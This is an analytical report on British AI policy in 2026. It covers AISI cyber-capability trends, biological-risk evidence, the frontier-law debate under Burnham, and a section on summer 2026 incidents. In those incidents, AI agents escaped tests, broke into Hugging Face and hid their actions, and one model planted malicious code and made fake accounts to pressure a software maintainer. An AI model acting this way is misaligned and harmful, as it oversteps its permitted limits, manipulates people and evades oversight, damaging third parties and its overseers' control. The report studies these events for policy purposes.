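AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the method. Each task requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The researchers timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They used each model's successes and failures to work out the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was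 16 minutes.

In February 2026 the researchers estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which ministers later rounded to five. Three months earlier, they had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by nearly six, which turns 16 minutes into about an hour and a half. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than even the faster trend implied.

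The exact rate is uncertain. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the researchers had timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit. The researchers had also capped the amount of text a model could process on each task to keep old and new results comparable, which understated what the models could do. But the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model the researchers left out, and data from METR, an American non-profit that tests models on a different set of software tasks, gave 4.2 months.

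The Institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in a long series of steps. In the May results, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them.

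AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range had taken five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design.

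| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's chief executive, said his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### From test networks to real attacks

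These results show what a model can do under conditions that favour the attacker. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help from the same product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the attack and stop it.

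A doubling time also cannot predict the number of attacks, which depends partly on how many criminals adopt the tools, what they can earn and how quickly their targets repair known faults. The researchers said in May that their evidence did not show how these abilities would work against defended systems.

For much of 2026, attacks did not rise as fast as test scores. In September the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had still not seen exploitation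 rise in line with the number of flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using software designed for testing a network's defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency had not seen attackers exploit any new kinds of weakness, and said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

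The claim that misuse was implausible has therefore proved wrong for cyber-attacks, although nothing on the scale of a national catastrophe has happened. The roundtable at Bletchley was about right when it said that models made attacks "slightly easier" and would become more dangerous as they improved. Events also partly support a warning from Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, that preparing for one spectacular attack could distract governments from ordinary software faults. Criminals are now using AI to find those faults.

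### The evidence on biology

The Institute has published less about biological weapons, partly because detailed results could help an attacker. Its trends report compared models with people who had PhDs in biology or chemistry. On open-ended questions, models first matched the experts in 2024 and later beat them by up to 60%. Models were also up to 90% better than the experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had gone wrong.

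A model that gives knowledgeable answers may still not help a novice. In 2023, officials had no comparison between non-experts using a model and those using only the internet. The AI Security Institute later made one, and found that those with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus in the laboratory.

This is the best public evidence against dismissing the biological risk, but it covers only the planning, and an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work. The safeguards on commercial models would also hinder anyone asking for help with a weapon. No known biological attack has depended on AI. The evidence shows that one obstacle has become smaller but does not establish how likely an attack is.

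### The incidents of summer 2026

On 7 September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) about incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute. In each, he wrote, people had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Agents had then reached real systems they were not supposed to touch, and some had tried to persuade real people to do things the agents' operators had not intended. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days.

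OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident on 21 July, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Its agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rough (2026) adds in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the agents took steps to hide what they had done. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own soon afterwards.

The Institute's incident also took place in July, during tests of hacking ability. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is planted in software that other people rely on. AISI (2026) reported that the model submitted the code and created fake accounts to press the software's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions in these tests, according to Abdullahi (2026). The Institute said the incident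 had caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

Narayan gave several reasons not to read too much into these incidents. Every incident arose in a testing or development environment, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. The Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. In some cases the operators had set up the environment wrongly or asked for something impossible. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after they reached the real internet. Narayan said existing security measures and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

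He also said that the affected organisations had met their own countries' security standards. The two statements are compatible, because the operators could have contained their agents better even though the victims had followed the rules. But they make the incidents harder to dismiss as a problem for careless companies, since a business that follows the rules can still be harmed by someone else's experiment.

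### What the incidents show about loss of control

The incidents leave little doubt that agents have acted beyond their operators' intentions. The companies disclosed them despite commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the Institute was admitting a failure in its own laboratory. According to Martin, models from Google and Meta, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, reached real systems during tests that summer.

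It is less clear what the agents' behaviour shows about their aims. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's software, so the attempt is evidence about its disposition as well as its ability. However, the researchers had given it hacking work, and it went too far in pursuing a task, which is different from wanting power for itself. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also not know that it is harming anyone. Motive matters for predicting what future models will do, but a successful attack would have done the maintainer much the same harm whatever the motive.

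There is good evidence that such acts can cause damage, though it rests partly on what might have happened. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. The incident at the Institute went no further than an attempt, but malicious code in widely used software can spread to everyone who installs it. Narayan reported no deaths or damage to essential services. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the Institute saw "a shift in the risk landscape" because a model can now do harm without anyone deliberately misusing it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, thought every company using agents should reconsider how it secures them.

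The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI could threaten human survival. People could still stop these agents, and the Institute halted all the relevant work when it discovered what had happened. To endanger humanity, an AI system would have to keep running while governments and companies tried to shut it down, get the resources it needed, and have a way to do harm worldwide. Breaking into a company's computers demonstrates none of these abilities, although such a system would probably need that skill.

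The incidents remove one of the main reasons people gave in 2023 for not worrying. Delegates at Bletchley thought existing models were easy to control because they needed a person to prompt them and usually failed at planning. The agents of 2026 worked for days without instructions, and some coordinated and concealed their activity. Anyone who still thinks human extinction from AI is science fiction now has to argue that these abilities will not develop much further, or that people will keep finding ways to contain them. Both are possible. Rough noted in October that experts still disagree about whether superintelligence could exist and whether anyone could control it.

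### Money for the Institute and for other regulators

Spending is one test of the displacement claim. The government started the Institute with £100 million over two financial years. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators build their expertise in AI. Greg Clark's committee of MPs called this sum clearly insufficient three months later.

The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Regulators of data protection, medicines and competition already had staff and budgets, while the Institute had to recruit staff and buy computing power from scratch. In its first year, it also spent some of its money studying bias. But the £10 million had to cover a lot of work, because these regulators were responsible for dealing with most of the harms in the open letter of October 2023, and ministers were relying on them instead of passing new laws.

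More recent announcements have also favoured security. In September 2026 Narayan cited £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving agents. He also cited £210 million for the security of public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. The last two sums should not count as spending on remote risks, because public services such as hospitals also need protection from ordinary criminals. He listed nothing for bias or AI at work, but his statement was about agents that had escaped from tests, so it would not be expected to cover those subjects.

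The regulators also probably would not have received this money otherwise. The £115 million comes from the Defence Investment Plan, and a defence budget is unlikely to fund investigations into unfair hiring software. The original £100 million could more easily have gone elsewhere, since ministers first announced it for developing British AI. On that evidence, the Institute's funding was at least as likely to have displaced support for industry as work on discrimination.

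### Laws on frontier AI and on present harms

Ministers made less use of legislation than of money, and the subject on which they did most was neither frontier models nor bias.

| Subject | What the government did | What it had not done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Voluntary testing by the Institute | Passed the binding law promised in 2024 |
| Bias | A £400,000 competition, a transparency standard for public bodies, and work on ways to check AI systems | Replaced the Institute's bias tests or passed a general law on automated decisions |
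| AI at work | Research by the Institute on jobs and on how far AI helps workers | Introduced a bill on AI at work, as civil-society groups had proposed |
| Deepfakes | The Online Safety Act, action on child abuse images, and new powers over illegal AI-generated content | Used those new powers |

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains the powers over illegal content, which let ministers make rules on AI safety without another Act. Rough found that ministers had not used them by mid-October.

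In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the Institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records Narayan's reply that some of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Enforcement can punish people after such images are made, but Dodds was asking about preventing them.

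Her example fits poorly with a simple version of the displacement claim. The Institute had no power to block a product, so it could not have kept Grok off the market whatever it found. A law requiring safety tests might have helped with both sexualised images and weapons, depending on what the tests covered. On this point, people worried about present harms and people worried about frontier risks both lost out when the bill stalled. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was still rejecting compulsory testing in December.

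Workers gained the least. The unions asked in 2023 for a say in decisions about AI, and nearly three years later their subject was still at the inquiry stage. MPs questioned Narayan and two other ministers in July 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

### Whether frontier work caused the gaps

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from the Institute itself. It had early access to new models, researchers who knew how to test them and a published experiment on social class. When Kyle removed bias from its work as part of a move towards security, he did not give another public body the same access or job. Britain therefore lost a source of evidence about how the newest models treat different groups of people.

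Even so, the Institute kept its other research on societal harms, so frontier work had not simply displaced the subject. The wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington is still the better explanation.

Outside the Institute, the gaps mostly have other causes. The transparency standard, for instance, was already failing when the Institute opened. Conservative and Labour ministers both preferred to leave existing regulators in charge of how organisations use AI, a policy Narayan still described as "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. A government with that policy might have given the regulators just as little even if it had no interest in frontier AI.

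A frontier law didn't take up Parliament's time either, because ministers never introduced one. They did find time for deepfakes and child abuse images, where the harm was visible and few people would defend the product. General rules on automated decisions would have affected many more businesses, when the government wanted them to adopt AI quickly.

Attention is harder to measure than money or law. A minister preparing for a summit on catastrophic risk has less time for the Electoral Commission or employment rights, and few officials know about AI. The closure of two advisory bodies in 2023 is consistent with attention shifting away from other issues. Measuring how much attention the frontier-risk agenda took from them would require internal records of how ministers and officials spent their time.

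The argument over priorities has also changed because some of the risks are no longer remote. Organisations already face AI-assisted attacks, and the government has begun using frontier models for defence. Two pilots helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In cyber security, at least, work on frontier AI now addresses a present harm, though it has done nothing comparable for people whom an algorithm has turned down for a job or a loan.

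## The argument over a frontier AI law under Andy Burnham, July to December 2026

Andy Burnham had been prime minister for one day when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the end of November he was warning that people could lose control of AI, but his government did not introduce the frontier AI bill that Labour had promised in 2024. By December its main objection to the bill was that Britain might lose access to models built abroad.

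MPs began pressing ministers soon after the summer's incidents. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who now attended Cabinet. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering new legal requirements.

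### The bill to ban superintelligence

Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill would ban the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter.

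The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement in 2027. This was probably the more useful half of their request, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and a British ban could not stop their research. A ban on deployment could still have kept a finished system off the British market.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but the bill had little chance of becoming law without ministers' support.

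The bill's definition of superintelligence was also a problem, since judges would have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had built one. A system can be dangerous well before it exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the bill would not have covered the agents that escaped their tests that summer because they were far from that level.

The letter shows that superintelligence had become a respectable subject. In 2024 Tina Stowell had warned ministers against "sci-fi" distractions, and two years later a former head of the civil service was asking the prime minister for a ban. Most of the signatories had no special knowledge of the technology, so the letter is not evidence that superintelligence is near.

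Sobel is a counterexample to the idea that people who worry about remote risks neglect present ones. Six days after he introduced his bill, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that he chairs, published a report on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and other systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

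The committee called existing law "patchy and confused" and said no single body coordinated the regulators. It also objected that developers could pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations were often less able to prevent harm. It asked for a new law, and Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that it also asked for an oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain.

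The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its summary that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, while taking important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. That fits the earlier evidence that ministers avoided general rules on AI mainly for the sake of growth.

### Narayan's claim that Britain already had a ban

Narayan had not ruled out legislation by 23 September, when he told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)).

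Narayan sounded more sceptical at Labour's party conference, where he said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his claim that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" based on the transformer, the design behind today's leading models.

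John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train a model on material they own or have licensed, so the obstacle is the difficulty and cost of obtaining rights to enormous amounts of text. A developer who copies text without permission risks being sued by its owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, cited Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty originally alleged that Stability had copied its pictures for training. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and abandoned that part of the claim.

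The Getty case also weakens Narayan's argument, because companies train most frontier models abroad and British customers can then use them. Copyright law was not an adequate substitute for Sobel's bill, which would have covered the development of a superintelligent system as well as its use in Britain.

Copyright law also takes no account of how dangerous a model is, so it could stop a harmless model trained on unlicensed novels and allow a dangerous one trained on licensed text. Under Keir Starmer, ministers had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work, which would have removed most of the supposed ban. A shortage of data centres is a practical obstacle that a rich enough investor could overcome.

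Narayan argued that nobody could build superintelligence in Britain. This differed slightly from the implausibility claim, because he did not need to show that superintelligence was impossible. His argument was a poor reason for calm, since a system built in California or Beijing could do harm in Britain.

### What remained of the science-fiction charge

On 1 October, Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that Narayan wanted a middle ground between "doomerism" and "boomerism". His complaint resembled the older charge of science fiction, but it was mainly about the mood in Westminster, and he evidently still expected serious harm. Nick Clegg was more dismissive later that month, when he called the idea of a murderous Terminator-type robot nonsense.

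Some American writers were dismissive too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called the press's obsession with "software-powered doomsday" a misdirection. He thought it hid a deadlier problem, which was that American regulators no longer worked.

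This is a strong form of the displacement claim, but it does not apply easily to Britain. The human rights committee had found too many regulators with too little coordination, which is a different problem from regulators that do not work. Coxon's short time at Anthropic is a fair reason to be cautious about his judgement, but the case for concern did not depend on him, because by then the Institute and several companies had reported agents acting beyond their instructions.

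Breese put the displacement claim more mildly, describing British legislators as "caught between two competing priorities": preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm. Her examples of present harm included damage to people's mental health and a false intelligence report that could have led to war. The two priorities compete for ministers' time, but they do not always need separate laws. For example, a duty to report serious incidents could cover both a false intelligence report and an agent that escaped from a laboratory.

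Critics also continued to make the capture claim. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) argued that letting developers decide how they are governed was a more immediate danger than machines destroying humanity. Stoller was writing about the United States, but British critics had a new example in Matt Clifford, who had made the case for urgency at Bletchley. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her September letter.

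Clifford's move shows how close the people who shaped the frontier-risk agenda were to the companies it concerned. But he took the job almost three years after the summit, and it does not show that he favoured Anthropic while working for Rishi Sunak. Onwurah objected that Clifford would now be overseeing public money for research in a field where his new employer had commercial interests.

### The measures of 12 October

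Eleven days after his complaint about doomerism was reported, Narayan gave a speech full of warnings at Imperial College London. He said Britain was entering "the age of super intelligence" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In January the government had told the Lords that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable.

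He also thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber-attack like a recent one on Australian healthcare, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Narayan illustrated his approach with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The state then appointed four inspectors to cover thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws.

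The comparison suits the Institute, which by then had more than a hundred technical experts, except that the factory inspectors had laws to enforce. When Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", he had no frontier AI law to make them obey.

The measures he announced dealt mostly with preparing for attacks. The Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from loss of control over AI as well as from criminals. It also wanted to find ways to identify and report near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre and the Institute would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident might develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

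Within days, ministers went further than the announcement had suggested and proposed a new clause for the bill that would cover AI companies anywhere in the world, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing.

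The clause would have used a cyber-security law to achieve some of what the missing frontier bill was meant to do. It was narrower than that bill because it depended on an essential service using the model, but broader because it could reach a developer whose model was nowhere near the frontier. Smith complained that the government had introduced such wide powers so late that Parliament had little time to examine them. The objection was reasonable, especially as Labour had never published its promised consultation on frontier AI.

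### The committee's ten gaps

On 13 October Byrne's committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and staff from the Institute. The next day it announced a long-term inquiry, and Byrne said Parliament could not leave companies free "to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

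The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first conclusions on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its 11 members, from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, most of which had already caused difficulty.

| Gap identified by the committee | Related event or problem since 2023 |
|---|---|
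| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | The Lords committee asked for warning signs of catastrophe, and ministers did not promise to publish them |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Companies were free to leave the testing agreement made at Bletchley |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Sunak complained that developers were marking their own homework |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test |
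| No required evidence of safety before release | Google released Gemini 2.5 without a safety card |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | Onwurah had to ask what reporting rules applied to the Hugging Face break-in |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The Institute could not have kept Grok off the market |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Meta could not recall downloaded copies of Llama |
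| Poor arrangements for liability and redress | Developers could pass liability to the organisations using their systems |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | MPs relied on evidence from people who had already left the companies |

The committee praised the Institute but said its success had depended on companies' cooperation. It wrote in its summary that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". Nor did it guarantee that companies would disclose incidents, or act if the Institute judged a model less safe than they did. The last point matters most for public safety, because finding a dangerous fault does not protect the public if the developer disagrees and releases the model anyway.

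The committee thought no single remedy would be enough and proposed five that would work together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with ways for people to seek redress
- criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

A duty to prevent harm would leave developers freer than detailed testing rules would to change their methods as the technology changed. But developers could not know whether they had met the duty until somebody decided how much risk was acceptable, which is probably why the committee put that decision first in its list of gaps.

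The committee gave both sides of the old argument about displacement something they had asked for. Digital rights would help people whom an algorithm had treated unfairly, and a power to halt deployment could be used against a model that helped terrorists. Ministers had not yet legislated for either, and it was unclear whether they would find time for both.

The committee also tried to reverse the government's argument about growth. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, but said people and businesses would not adopt the technology unless they trusted it. The £38 billion comes from the top of the OECD's range, and the bottom would give about £12 billion. Neither figure measures how much of the gain depends on safety law. Still, in Munich, Peter Kyle had made a similar argument about trust.

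### Burnham's warning of 30 November

Burnham appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) begins with Byrne asking about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop".

Burnham replied by reading from a letter the Institute had sent him the day before. Its staff wrote that they had evidence companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They were very unsure how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, though they were still "highly uncertain", that on the present course AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

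In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves. He told the committee that he did not want to alarm anybody or "create a sense that all is doom". Sunak had tried to strike a similar balance in October 2023, but he had described complete loss of control as the least likely danger on his list, whereas Burnham treated it as something governments needed to prevent soon.

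He also mentioned a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks were good reasons for better cyber defences, but they were cases of misuse and gave little evidence of whether an AI system would escape control. Burnham relied mainly on the Institute and on what the companies had told him for evidence of that danger.

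Burnham had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He said people in the industry were becoming worried and had told him that intervention was needed. Anyone making the capture claim would find this suspicious. Byrne complained more specifically that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. The Institute's letter makes Burnham's warning more credible than the companies' word alone would, although the Institute depended on those companies for access to their models.

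Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage risks, possibly while working inside the laboratories.
4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

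Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. The principles overlap with the report's recommendations on reporting and verification, but the committee wanted legal powers, while Burnham was only asking companies to cooperate for now. Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he would chair, and said the Institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The recent Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for defending public services against cyber-attacks. Burnham's office promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but announced no frontier AI bill.

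He also credited Sunak with founding the Institute, which he called "a global asset". Critics had mocked Sunak three years earlier for worrying about loss of control of AI, and Burnham, a Labour prime minister, now put that concern at the centre of his foreign policy on AI.

### Whether a law would cut Britain off

On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for independent researchers to test advanced models before release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she compared such testing to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the Institute's annual funding of £80 million.

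The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that testing should not become a legal duty. He said dealing with AI was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). American and Chinese companies were building the leading models, and he feared that if Britain legislated alone it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin also reported that officials feared the Institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

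This objection holds even if the risks are real. Reynolds acknowledged that more capable models create security problems, and argued that Britain needed the same models to deal with them. If criminals are using AI to find flaws in hospital software, a hospital without good AI of its own is in more danger. The argument becomes stronger as the threat grows, so someone who thought the threat was science fiction could not use it in this form. Smith, who also wrote that the risks were real, had made much the same case in October.

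There is some evidence that regulation delays products. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The figure was 11% in the European Union, which has the AI Act. The gap suggests that a British law might cause some additional delay, though other differences between the two markets could also explain it. Britain's figure was 7% without any frontier law, so some of the delays have other causes. The figures also combine delayed and withheld releases, so they do not show that a testing law would keep the best models out of a country.

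How much a company would resent a law also depends on what it requires. Reynolds was answering calls to slow AI development as well as calls for testing, which would impose very different burdens. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same programme that companies should pause training. A pause would stop their main work. A duty to let the Institute test a finished model would mostly make compulsory what several companies already did voluntarily. They might still object to the precedent, or to a regulator that could block a release after a bad result.

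Losing the Institute's early access is a more serious concern than losing the sale of finished products. A company has a commercial reason to sell in Britain, but it gains less from showing British officials an unreleased model, and might share less if it resented the law. But the voluntary system does not secure this access either, as Byrne's committee had pointed out. Ministers have to weigh the risk that companies will stop cooperating because of a law against the risk that they will stop for their own reasons.

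Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne has the better legal argument, since countries routinely set safety standards for imported cars and medicines. The government had already sought powers over foreign developers weeks earlier, in its clause for the cyber-security bill. The committee had recommended new laws while acknowledging that most leading developers were based outside British jurisdiction.

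Reynolds's main worry, however, was that companies would not accept Parliament's terms, and Byrne's reply does not show that they would. A company might decide that the British market was too small to justify the trouble, or release its models in Britain later than elsewhere. Rules on sales would also do little about agents that escaped from an American laboratory before they went on sale. Britain could demand evidence about a developer's internal controls as a condition of sale, but it could not inspect a building in San Francisco without help from the company or the American government. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to control, because a law could penalise British businesses for using them but criminals would ignore it.

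Under an international agreement, companies would gain less by withholding models from any one country. But such an agreement would need support from the United States and China, which have strong reasons not to slow their own developers. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has kept open the option of introducing British protections before the talks finish. If he does, he will have to answer his business secretary's objection.
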